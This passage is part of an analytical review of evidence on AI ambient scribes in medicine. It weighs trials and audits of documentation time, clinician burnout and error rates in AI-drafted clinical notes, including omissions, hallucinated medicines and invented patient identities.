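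Two more randomised studies provide weaker evidence. In *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging* (2025), 25 volunteers in community primary care used DAX for three months and 20 did not. The seven heaviest users spent 1.4 fewer minutes on each note for simple visits, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.38). In *Comparing ambient scribes* (2026), Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues gave 160 clinicians at Duke University's medical centre two scribes in random order. Burnout scores improved with both, and one product saved about three more minutes a day than the other. Because nobody in the study went without a scribe, it cannot show how much either product helped.

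### Five health systems and 8,581 clinicians

The trials are small, and each covers one health system. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (*JAMA*, 1 April 2026), covers far more people but has a weaker design. It followed 8,581 outpatient clinicians at five US academic health systems that introduced scribes between June 2023 and August 2025. The study counts the 1,809 who received access to DAX, Abridge or Ambience as adopters, whether or not they used the tool.

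At four of the five systems, eligible clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so adopters may have differed from the rest from the start. The study deals with this through a method called difference-in-differences. It first measures how much each group changed over time and then subtracts one change from the other. Adopters went from 2.68 hours of documentation per eight scheduled patient hours to 2.57, while non-adopters went from 2.55 to 2.66:

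$$(2.57 - 2.68) - (2.66 - 2.55) = -0.22 \text{ hours} \approx -13 \text{ minutes}$$

The study's full model gives a saving of 16.0 minutes. It accounts for the growth in documentation among clinicians without the scribe, as well as differences between individual clinicians, calendar months and visit numbers. A simple before-and-after comparison would have shown a saving of only about seven minutes because it would have left out that growth.

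The method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the scribe. The study checked whether the groups had moved roughly in parallel beforehand, and they mostly had. But this check cannot rule out that clinicians asked for a scribe just as something else in their work was changing.

The main results, per eight scheduled patient hours, were:

- Adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation, a fall of 10%.
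- They spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the EHR overall, a fall of 3%.
- Their after-hours EHR time fell by 3.1 minutes, which was not statistically significant.

Adopters also saw 0.49 more patients a week (1.7%) than they otherwise would have. In the raw figures, both groups saw fewer patients over time, but the adopters' numbers fell by less. Rotenstein and colleagues estimated the extra revenue at $167 per clinician per month, or about $2,000 a year. They multiplied billed visits by Medicare's rates, so the estimate may reflect higher billing codes as well as extra visits. It does not subtract the cost of the scribe.

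Adopters saved 16 minutes of documentation per eight scheduled patient hours, which is about a full day of clinic. *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time by 16 minutes* (Shroff, 2026) reported the saving per encounter, which can't be right. Adopters started with about 161 minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours, so saving 16 minutes a visit would have eliminated all of it after ten visits. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* gave the saving "per day", which is closer but can also mislead, because many academic doctors spend only part of the week in clinic. Adopters averaged about 28 visits a week. If each visit took half an hour, they had about 14 scheduled hours and saved about 28 minutes of documentation a week.

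The main analysis found no significant saving in after-hours time, but that result depends on which sites are included and which statistical model is used. The saving became significant when the researchers excluded either Mass General Brigham, which supplied 5,007 of the 6,772 non-adopters, or the University of California, Davis. It was also significant in one alternative model. The main estimate is compatible with anything from a saving of about seven minutes per eight scheduled hours to no saving.

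Some groups gained much more than others:

- Primary care clinicians saved 26.9 minutes of documentation, against 7.0 for surgical specialists.
- Nurse practitioners and physician assistants saved 27.6 minutes, against 13.3 for attending physicians.
- Women saved 19.9 minutes and men 10.8.

*Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) reports a similar gap at another system, where nurse practitioners and physician assistants saved 2.5 times as much time a day as physicians.

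Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes, compared with 9.8 for the others. This could be because people whom a tool helps tend to keep using it, so hospitals might not save as much time by pushing everyone to use it more. The widely quoted figure that only 32% of adopters used it this often is too low. It divides 577 frequent users by all 1,809 adopters, including 452 for whom the systems had no usage data. Among those with data, the share is 43%.

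The study did not measure burnout, and its most reliable estimates cover only the first five months after a clinician got access.

### What smaller comparisons add

Controlled studies had produced modest results well before 2026. A 2024 study from Wake Forest and Advocate Health compared DAX users with similar clinicians who did not have it. Healthcare IT News' *Ambient AI doesn't improve efficiency across the board, study finds* reported few significant differences, although heavy users spent about 7% less time on documentation than the control group. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a review of early studies, includes one of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users went from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per note, while non-users in the same setting went from 5.0 to 4.7. A before-and-after study would report a saving of half a minute per note, but the saving relative to non-users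 was about 12 seconds.

AI scribes can save time on notes but add work after hours. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a study that matched 99 DAX users with similar peers. Users' documentation time fell by about 46 seconds per patient, but their after-hours EHR time rose significantly. Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, found the same pattern on a much smaller scale at Stanford. Across 10,344 emergency visits between February 2025 and March 2026, physicians using DAX spent 72.6 fewer seconds on documentation during the shift and 9.1 more seconds after it.

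Stanford's physicians decided visit by visit whether to use the scribe, and they chose it for younger and less seriously ill patients. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that scribe visits mostly did not involve less time on unrelated tasks such as entering orders. Less time on those tasks would have suggested that the visits were simply easier. The researchers calculate that using the scribe in 20 visits would save 24 minutes per eight-hour shift, but physicians used it in only 18.2% of visits, and at that rate the saving is about four minutes.

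Tan and Heng (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, had trained observers time 169 consultations in Singapore, because software logs can miss work done away from the keyboard. Nine clinicians each worked with and without a scribe that their hospital had built. Documentation took 4.5 minutes with the scribe and 5.3 without it, a 15% reduction. Neither the visits nor the total time per patient was significantly shorter. Clinicians looked at their patients for 77.1% of the consultation with the scribe, compared with 69.6% without it.

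In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care clinicians spent 69.1% less time on documentation with a scribe in simulated visits. None of the studies in real clinics found a reduction nearly that large. Clinicians there already have templates and shortcuts, and many use the scribe for only some of their patients.

The comparison also depends on what the AI scribe replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* lists a pilot in which physicians spent 4.3 minutes in each adult patient's notes with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. A hospital that replaces human scribes with AI may save money, but its physicians may spend more time on notes.

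### Before-and-after studies

The best-known burnout figures come from studies with no control group. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians at six health systems before they started using Abridge and again after 30 days, between February and October 2024. The share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. The paper's summary lists 263 participants, but the burnout result is based on about 186 of them, mainly because one health system did not ask the burnout question.

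At Mass General Brigham, burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4% after 42 days, and from 52.6% to 30.7% among those who answered at 84 days, according to *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* (August 2025). The pilot enrolled 873 people there, according to HealthDay's *Ambient documentation technology helps to reduce clinician burnout* (2025). The percentages imply that about 265 people answered at 42 days and 192 at 84 days, so the later result covers little more than a fifth of those who enrolled.

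Without a control group, such falls in burnout could have causes other than the scribe. People often volunteer for help when work is at its worst, and many would have felt better a month later anyway. Clinicians who disliked the tool may not have bothered with the second survey. In Olson and colleagues' study, 451 people joined and 272 completed both surveys. Replies were not anonymous, Abridge itself sent out the survey at five of the six systems, and the second survey put "With Abridge" before the questions. Clinicians who wanted to keep the scribe had a reason to answer favourably. Independent researchers did the analysis, and Olson and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems.

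A smaller pilot in Hawaii found a less impressive change. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) followed 79 clinicians using Abridge for three months. Burnout fell from 59.5% to 50.6%, which was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against a benefit, because with only 79 people a real fall of nine percentage points could easily fail to reach significance. The analysis also appears to treat the two surveys as if different people had answered them, which makes a real change harder to detect.

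Before-and-after studies now extend beyond outpatient clinics to hospital care. Patient Safety Learning's *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (2026) summarises one, dated 16 September 2026, that covered several hospital sites and professions and concluded that a scribe reduces the documentation burden. It has the same weakness as the other before-and-after studies.

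Pooling the studies does not remove these problems. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of clinical AI, including scribes. In its pooled results, work exhaustion fell by 0.35 points across three scribe studies (confidence interval 0.12 to 0.58), and the odds of burnout fell by roughly half across three before-and-after studies.

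The prediction intervals for both results include the possibility of no effect. A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average effect across settings, while a prediction interval estimates the range in which the effect would fall at a new hospital. For exhaustion, the prediction interval ran from a fall of 1.03 points to a rise of 0.33. It is wide because the standard formula is extremely cautious with only three studies. The studies gave no sign of disagreeing with each other, so the interval is not evidence that scribes make exhaustion worse in some hospitals. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low for burnout and moderate for mental workload, and they note that it comes from volunteers who adopted early.

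### Longer notes

Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, reported in November on a study that linked scribes to modestly less documentation time and longer notes. In Hawaii, frequent users' notes grew by 7%, from 5,741 to 6,121 characters. At Stanford, however, emergency physicians' notes were about 690 characters shorter when they used the scribe, so length probably depends on the specialty and on what the notes looked like before.

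Longer notes take more time to read, and the next reader may be a nurse or a specialist without a scribe. Comparisons within one hospital could also overstate the time scribes save, because non-adopters' own EHR time goes up if they have to read longer notes from their colleagues.

### Why do burnout scores improve more than the clock does?

| Study | Comparison | Time | Burnout or exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|
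| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* | 238 physicians, randomised | 9.5% less per note with Nabla; no clear change with DAX | Exhaustion down 0.23 (Nabla) and 0.32 (DAX) on a 0–4 scale |
| Afshar and Baumann | 66 practitioners, random start dates | 22 fewer minutes a day on notes | Burnout score down 0.44 on a 1–5 scale |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 1,809 adopters, 6,772 non-adopters | 16 fewer minutes per eight scheduled hours | Not measured |
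| Harvey and colleagues | 79 clinicians, before and after | 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes (45 frequent users) | 59.5% to 50.6%, not significant |
| Olson and colleagues | 263 clinicians, before and after | 0.9 fewer after-hours hours a week, by their own estimate | 51.9% to 38.8% |

Part of the gap comes from how studies report burnout. Olson and colleagues count anyone who scores at least 3 out of 5 as burnt out, so a small improvement can move a clinician out of that category. In the same data, the odds of burnout fell by 74%, the share of clinicians with burnout fell by a quarter, and the average score fell by about a tenth, from 4.59 to 4.12 on a rescaled ten-point range. The fall in the average score looks much closer to the 10% saving in documentation time.

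UCLA's physicians used their scribes in about a third of visits. This low use cannot explain the gap between the effects on exhaustion and time, because it would dilute both equally.

Clinicians are also poor judges of how much time they save. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* cites a study of 252 physicians in which 86.5% believed they spent less time on documentation, but this belief was not associated overall with the measured change. In Hawaii, the number of clinicians who reported working at least eight hours a week in the EHR outside clinic fell from 25 to 6, but the after-hours time logged by frequent users fell by less than four minutes a day, which was not significant. If clinicians feel better because they think they have gained hours, part of the benefit may fade as they notice that they haven't. The UW Health trial found no sign of fading, but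 it lasted only 24 weeks.

Another possibility is that scribes make the work easier without making it much shorter. A doctor without one has to listen, examine, think and remember what to write, often while typing. The Hawaii clinicians rated the mental demand of writing notes at 12.3 out of 20 before the pilot and 6.6 during it. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the *JAMA* study, said in Mass General Brigham's announcement that the time savings were "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout". The extra eye contact in Singapore also fits this explanation, and it was measured by observers rather than reported by clinicians. In Hawaii, clinicians gave themselves higher marks for undivided attention, but the share of frequent users' patients who said their clinician had definitely listened carefully rose only from 92.6% to 93.2%, perhaps because it was already so high.

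The explanation least favorable to the tool is that clinicians like it and answer accordingly. Nearly all of the ten UW Health practitioners who gave interviews said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if they lost the scribe. Random assignment cannot remove this bias, because clinicians in the waiting group knew they were waiting.

Goodwill alone probably doesn't explain the fall in burnout, though, because it should have raised other well-being scores too, and professional fulfilment hardly rose. It increased by only 0.14 points at UW Health. At Mass General Brigham, the share of clinicians who counted as fulfilled went from 34.0% to 37.4% after 42 days, which was not significant, while burnout fell by 21 percentage points. This suggests that scribes relieve a specific kind of tiredness but do little to make doctors' work more rewarding. The randomised trials give the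 most believable estimate of that relief, a quarter to just under half a point on a five-point scale. Resignations and sick leave would be a better test than another questionnaire, but they take longer to change than the two to six months these trials lasted.

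## How often are the notes wrong?

Researchers who don't work for a scribe vendor have found at least one error in 31% to 70% of the drafts that ambient scribes write, depending largely on what they counted as an error. In a 2024 clinic pilot, physicians judged that 5.3% of drafts contained a mistake that could do serious harm if left uncorrected. These figures describe drafts before clinicians edit them, and there is much less evidence on how many errors remain afterward.

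### Two audits from 2024

MedStar Health, a hospital system based around Washington, DC, ran one of the first independent tests of commercial AI scribes. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (2025), Biro and colleagues turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher read the patient's lines and a medical resident read the doctor's while one of two scribes listened. Two residents read each script with each product, which gave 22 drafts per product. The residents marked errors in the drafts, and two reviewers sorted the errors into omissions, additions, wrong statements, and irrelevant or misplaced text. The team submitted the paper in August 2024, so it tested versions from before then.

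The residents found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 drafts (70%). The two products made almost the same number of errors, 66 and 61, but of different kinds. Omissions made up 83% of the first product's errors and 54% of the second's. Irrelevant or misplaced text made up 6% of the first product's errors and 25% of the second's.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit by the University of California, Davis, of drafts from real visits. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. They rated 356 of those drafts (4.7%), all from their own clinics. They reported whether each draft left out anything they would have written, contained anything nobody had discussed, or wrongly included or misattributed something from the conversation. They also reported bias, meaning wording or gaps that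 might lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable patients. They rated the harm each error could do if uncorrected, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

Omissions appeared in 18% of drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, wrongly included information in 9.3% and bias in 1.1%. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5. One of these errors was an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another was the omission of a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue.

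Taylor and colleagues conclude that 94.7% of drafts were free from significant errors, but they count only errors rated 4 or 5 as significant. One physician gave a 3 to a draft that wrongly listed the patient as taking methadone. Only 68% of drafts got a perfect score, and even that share may be too high, because the counts appear to leave out errors rated 0, such as advice on substance abuse that the physician never gave.

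The physicians typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit, largely from memory, so they probably missed some omissions. Each was asked for 20 ratings, but the typical physician returned 11, so the results could be biased in either direction. If the 5.3% held for the whole pilot, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained a potentially serious error.

### A census of products from 2026

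The most detailed audit, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), ran 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial scribes and collected 565 drafts, most in August 2026 and the rest in June. None of the consultations involved a real patient. In 57 of them British clinicians saw actors, 45 were simulated American visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40, most of them with deliberate traps of the kind scribes tend to fall into. The researchers work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in showing that evaluation matters. However, they used none of their own products and published their prompts and findings.

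The team used AI models both to propose errors and to try to refute them:

1. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, went through every draft 12 times. Eleven passes each looked for one known kind of error, and the last looked for anything else. They produced 13,678 suspected errors.
2. The same model dropped the ones it considered unimportant, which left 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 separately checked each remaining suspicion against the whole note and transcript. Their instructions were to reject it if rejecting it was at all defensible. When the two disagreed, a third model, GPT-5.4, decided.

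Only 618 suspected errors remained, and many were repeats, because different passes could find the same mistake. Fox and colleagues estimate that they represent about 265 distinct errors. The 618 suspected errors appeared in 177 drafts, or 31.3%.

A physician on the team then checked a sample without seeing which items had survived, and agreed with 20 of 21 surviving errors. An outside clinician agreed with 12 of 12. Both also looked at some of the suspicions that the models had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 to be real errors. This suggests that the 31.3% is too low, but it could also mean that clinicians tend to agree with whatever they are shown in an audit, since the two disagreed with only one of 46 items.

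The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. One draft replaced a patient's ibuprofen for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the draft recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who relied on that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Two of the three products also recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. One doctor said they would normally examine a patient's rash but couldn't, and the draft still described the rash under physical examination.

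The second-largest group of errors was invented identities. When a patient's name was inaudible, one product called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Products also guessed patients' sex and turned "yesterday" into a calendar date. The products in this test had no patient record, but a scribe connected to the EHR would usually have the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of drafts with a verified error falls from 31.3% to 24.8%. The lower figure is probably the better guide to hospital use, although it assumes that a connected record would prevent all of those errors and cause no new ones.

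The error rate also varied by type of consultation. It was 43.4% for the British recordings, 28.3% for the American simulations, and 17.2% for the team's own scripts. The traps therefore did not inflate the overall result, which would have been about 37% without those scripts.

Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review the suspected errors in 115 of the drafts again, changing only the instruction. The model was now to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor. It confirmed 79.0% of the suspected errors, compared with 9.3% under the original strict instruction, and the share of drafts with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The choice of model also mattered. GPT-5.5, working alone under the strict instruction, found errors in 54.8% of the same drafts. "One note in three" is therefore the result for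 a strict standard, and under the lenient one almost every draft contained something to correct.

### From sentences to notes

Some of the lowest published error rates are calculated per sentence instead of per note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) found hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences, and the notes omitted 3.45% of transcript sentences. The study first appeared as a preprint in September 2024. Most of its authors worked at Tortus AI, a British scribe vendor.

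The researchers took transcripts of 25 mock consultations from the same British collection that Fox and colleagues later used. They produced 450 notes from them with 18 set-ups, mostly different prompts and workflows for GPT-4. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and looked for clinically relevant sentences that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The software started from written transcripts, so the study doesn't include errors that speech recognition would have added.

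A clinician signs whole notes, so the chance of an error per note is the more useful figure. The notes averaged 29 sentences. If each sentence of a 30-sentence note has a 1.47% chance of being hallucinated, and the errors are independent of each other, then

$$P(\text{at least one hallucination}) = 1 - (1 - 0.0147)^{30} \approx 36\%$$

A rate of about one sentence in 68 therefore becomes more than one note in three.

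Independence means that an error in one sentence doesn't change the chance of errors in the others, which is probably wrong. If speech recognition mishears a drug's name, the wrong drug can appear in the history, the medication list and the plan. Some visits are also harder for the scribe because the room is noisy or a relative keeps interrupting, so their notes collect several errors while notes from easy visits have none. When errors cluster like this, fewer notes are affected. Given the average of 1.47%, the share of notes with an error could be anywhere from 1.5%, if all the errors fall in the same few notes, to 44%, if no note has more than one. The independence assumption gives a figure near the top of that range.

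The other audits show how much errors cluster in practice. Biro and colleagues found an average of 2.9 errors per draft. If those errors had fallen at random, only two or three of the 44 drafts would have been error-free, but 13 were. Fox and colleagues found 265 errors in 565 drafts. At random, those errors would have affected about 37% of the drafts, but they affected 31%.

Asgari and colleagues' average also mixes very different set-ups. One set-up, which broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from them, produced 54 of the study's 191 hallucinations in only 25 notes. Excluding it lowers the calculated chance of a hallucination in a 30-sentence note from 36% to about 29%. One of the best set-ups made three hallucinations in 25 notes, so at most 12% of its notes had one. Because a hospital uses one vendor's set-up and not the average of 18, the 36% illustrates how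 sentence rates convert to note rates but does not estimate any product's error rate.

A consultation had about 110 transcript sentences on average, so an omission rate of 3.45% means that each note left out nearly four clinically relevant sentences. Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations are more dangerous, because an individual hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission was (44% compared with 16.7%). But omissions were so much more common that the study found 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations.

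### Why the figures disagree

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed reporting checklist for studies of AI summaries in medicine, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates. Much of the disagreement comes from the unit being counted. Using the same collection of mock consultations, Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, while Fox and colleagues found errors in 43.4% of drafts, counting omissions and other errors as well as hallucinations. A rate of 1.47% of sentences could mean hallucinations in up to about 42% of notes, so the two results are much closer than they look.

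In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026), 47% of the staff who answered a survey about an outpatient trial said they had seen hallucinations. This is the share of people who ever noticed one, so it would rise with longer use even if the tool didn't change.

Studies also differ in what they count as an error, including whether they accept reasonable inferences such as "hypertension" in the invented note about the dizzy patient. Fox and colleagues describe a vendor's study in which accepting such inferences lowered the share of notes with a hallucination from 35.2% to 9.1%. Another vendor's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of its notes, while clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. When ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were real, their agreement was only a little better than chance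 (0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

Omissions show the effect of the threshold most clearly. They made up 54% to 86% of all errors in the human-reviewed audits that Fox and colleagues compare with their census, but only 23% in the census itself. The models reviewing the census could reject a suspected omission because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note or didn't seem important enough. They confirmed 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. It is much easier to show that a sentence has no support in the transcript than to prove that a missing one should have been in the note. The low share of omissions in the census is therefore not evidence that newer scribes have stopped leaving things out.

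Studies report more similar error rates when they count errors in the same way. Taylor and colleagues found omissions in 18% of drafts, and Fox and colleagues found them in 15.4%. This similarity only weakly supports both figures, because one study relied on physicians' memories and the other on a deliberately strict panel of models, and both methods probably miss omissions.

The share of drafts with a serious error is the most important figure and the least certain. Physicians in Taylor and colleagues' study reported serious errors in 5.3% of drafts. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, led a 2025 study of five scribes in 14 simulated visits. It found an average of 3.0 errors per case with the potential for moderate to severe harm, according to The Hospitalist. Checking notes from simulated visits against a list of required facts will turn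 up more errors than asking a busy physician to fill out a 38-second form. Fox and colleagues' census found important errors in 24.8% of drafts, a result between the other two. Scribe adopters in Rotenstein and colleagues' study saw an average of 28 patients a week. A clinician who recorded that many visits would get one or two drafts a week with a serious error at the 5.3% rate, and about seven with an important error at the 24.8% rate.

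### Do human notes contain as many errors?

The main reply to these audits is that clinicians' own notes contain errors too. Templates introduce some errors, and doctors who finish their notes in the evening forget things. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which human-written notes averaged one error and four omissions. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* describes omissions as particularly common in existing intensive-care documentation. Biro, Taylor, Fox and their colleagues examined only the scribes' drafts, so their three audits can't show whether scribes made medical records better or worse.

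The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the US health service for military veterans, made the largest independent comparison, which Ashok Reddy of the University of Washington and colleagues published in April 2026. Actors and clinicians recorded five simulated primary care visits, and 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the recordings. The clinicians included doctors, pharmacists and nurse care managers, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing whether a person or a machine had written each one. They used a modified PDQI-9, a rating scale for clinical notes, that gives up to five points for each of ten qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness and freedom from hallucination.

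The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five visits. The gap was widest for a patient with acute low back pain, where the clinicians averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the scribes 20.3. The scribes' score is about two out of five per question, and the lowest possible total is 10 if each quality starts at one point. Most reports quote this visit, but its gap was unusually large. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) also gives the scores for chest pain (42.2 against 34.8) and heart failure (38.4 against 32.8), where the gaps were about seven and six points. Across all the visits, the scribes trailed most on thoroughness, by 1.23 points out of five, followed by organisation and usefulness, according to HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026).

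The PDQI-9 is an unreliable measure. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which two ratings of the same emergency department notes hardly correlated (0.07, where 1 would be a perfect match). But random disagreement among raters would not have favoured the human notes in every visit and on all ten qualities. The more serious problem is that the clinicians worked from a recording with no patient waiting, and presumably wrote better notes than they would have at the end of a full clinic. The VHA also compared the scribes' unedited drafts with clinicians' finished notes, and no scribe vendor claims that its drafts are ready to sign. The study therefore shows that clinicians can write much better notes than these scribes could, but not whether they usually do.

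Some vendors have studied this question too. Fox and colleagues describe one vendor study that found hallucinations in 31% of a scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. The direction of the difference is more believable because it goes against the vendor's interest. The rating was a single yes-or-no question, though, and the 20% figure may include notes with information that the physicians knew from elsewhere.

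Asgari and colleagues conclude, more favourably, that a carefully designed system can make fewer errors than people do. The set-up that did best on omissions left out no major facts and had about two errors of any kind per note, compared with five per human note in the earlier study. But different judges counted the human errors under different rules. The researchers also appear to have improved their prompts on the same 25 consultations they used to measure the results, which usually makes a system look better than it would on new ones. In one further experiment, their own clinicians wrote notes from transcripts, but it was too small to settle the question.

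Reviews of the wider literature are also more favourable to AI scribes. *For the record* (2026), a review of scribes in dentistry and other health care, calls the evidence mixed. It finds that reviewers often prefer AI notes, and that the notes score well for organisation and thoroughness on scales like the PDQI-9. Organisation and thoroughness were two of the scribes' three worst qualities in the VHA study. The studies it covers used varied designs and inputs, and no scribe can document well what it failed to capture.

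AI and clinicians seem to perform more similarly when the task involves no listening. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated primary care records. They found 11 errors in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians', and rated the AI summary higher overall in 25 of 70 cases. However, summarizing a written record doesn't require listening, which is the hardest part of a scribe's job.

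The direct comparisons suggest that an unedited draft is worse than a note that a clinician writes with enough time. For patients, it matters more how an edited draft compares with the note that a tired clinician would otherwise have written, but Anderson told Federal Practitioner that no current research examines the edited version.

### What makes errors more likely

Poor sound is the most obvious risk. The worst score in the VHA study came from a visit with background noise, and the gap was also unusually wide in a visit where the patient and clinician wore masks. Two of the five visits had accented speech, according to NEJM Clinician. Since only one visit had noise and only one had masks, the study can't separate the effect of the sound from the difficulty of the case. But the human note-takers worked from the same recordings and still averaged 43.8 points on the noisy one.

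A Canadian test found that noise was less of a problem than extra voices. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, played recordings of four simulated visits to six scribes used in primary care. This test was separate from the one in Ontario's procurement. All six scribes coped with typing, shuffled paper and office sounds. Interruptions caused more trouble, and one product put part of an unrelated conversation into the note. Two products often could not tell three speakers apart and attributed a third person's words to the patient. This matters for children and older patients, who often have someone else speak for them.

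All six products omitted something, most often details of the current illness or the patient's social circumstances. Some also lost precision. For example, a Colles fracture, a specific break of the wrist, became a "fracture" in one place and a "dog fracture" in another. Ha and colleagues still rated three of the products' notes as excellent and three as good, because they used a three-point scale to compare the products with each other and did not require error-free notes.

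The evidence on medication names conflicts. Ha and colleagues found no wrong drug names in their notes, but four visits offer few chances for such an error. The census's errors included the emollient cream Cetraben recorded as the antihistamine cetirizine, and a paracetamol dose that the draft halved. Menz and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, tested a scribe that used a camera as well as a microphone in simulated interviews about patients' medicines. It got 46 of 2,160 pieces of information wrong (2.1%), including eight drug names. Five of those eight were products that combine two drugs, such as dutasteride with tamsulosin, which it recorded as solifenacin with tamsulosin. Fox and colleagues report that adding video removed almost all of the omissions that the scribe made from sound alone. If that holds in real clinics, some omissions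 happen because a microphone can't pick up the information, and a better language model would not fix them.

Errors also become more likely when the conversation lacks something a note normally contains. The examinations in telephone consultations, the invented names and the definite answer to an inaudible allergy question all fit this pattern. Asgari and colleagues got fewer errors after several changes to a prompt, including an instruction to write "unknown" when the transcript didn't give a problem's status. Vendors could add such an instruction cheaply, but the census shows that products were still filling these gaps with guesses in 2026.

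### Do errors fall more heavily on some patients?

Patients who need an interpreter face an extra source of error. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) tested two scribes on simulated visits containing 20 interpreter mistakes. One scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes and the other repeated 12. The scribes repeated 8 and 10 of the 10 mistakes that misrepresented the patient, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 that misrepresented the clinician, probably because they could use the clinician's own words. Twenty mistakes are too few for precise rates, but the difference is large. Mistakes about the patient are unusually hard to catch because the clinician who checks the draft relies on the same interpreter as the scribe to understand the patient.

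*Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, a policy article, points out that word error rates also vary across speakers and argues that vendors should report them transparently. A clinic can't tell from a vendor's average, such as the 12.7% that Abridge reports, how well the tool will transcribe its own patients' speech. The VHA's two visits with accented speech are too few to show this either.

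There is even less direct evidence about bias. Taylor and colleagues' physicians saw it in four drafts and rated two of them 4 for potential harm. Unfair treatment is hard to spot in a single note because the reader would need to know how the scribe would have described a different patient who said the same things. In the outpatient trial's staff survey, 16% of respondents reported bias, but they mostly meant that the tool favoured particular diagnoses. Fox and colleagues did not look for biased or stigmatising language, and they warn readers not to take that as a rate of zero. All of their consultations were in English.

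### How old are the results?

| Audit | Material | Who judged | When the tools ran | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 44 drafts from scripted visits, 2 products | Residents who read the doctor's part | Before August 2024 | 70% of drafts had an error |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 drafts from real visits, 1 product | The physicians who saw the patients | July–August 2024 | Omissions in 18%, hallucinations in 11.5%, potentially serious errors in 5.3% |
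| Asgari and colleagues | 450 notes from mock transcripts | Two doctors per note | Before mid-September 2024 | 1.47% of note sentences hallucinated, 3.45% of transcript sentences omitted |
| Ha and colleagues | 4 simulated visits, 6 products | Researchers, with clinical advisers | Before July 2025 | All products omitted something |
| Reddy and colleagues | 5 simulated visits, 11 products | 30 blinded raters | Before April 2026 | Scribes scored below clinicians in all visits |
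| Fox and colleagues | 565 drafts from recorded or scripted visits, 3 products | AI models, with clinicians checking samples | June and August 2026 | 31.3% of drafts had a verified error, 24.8% without identities and dates |

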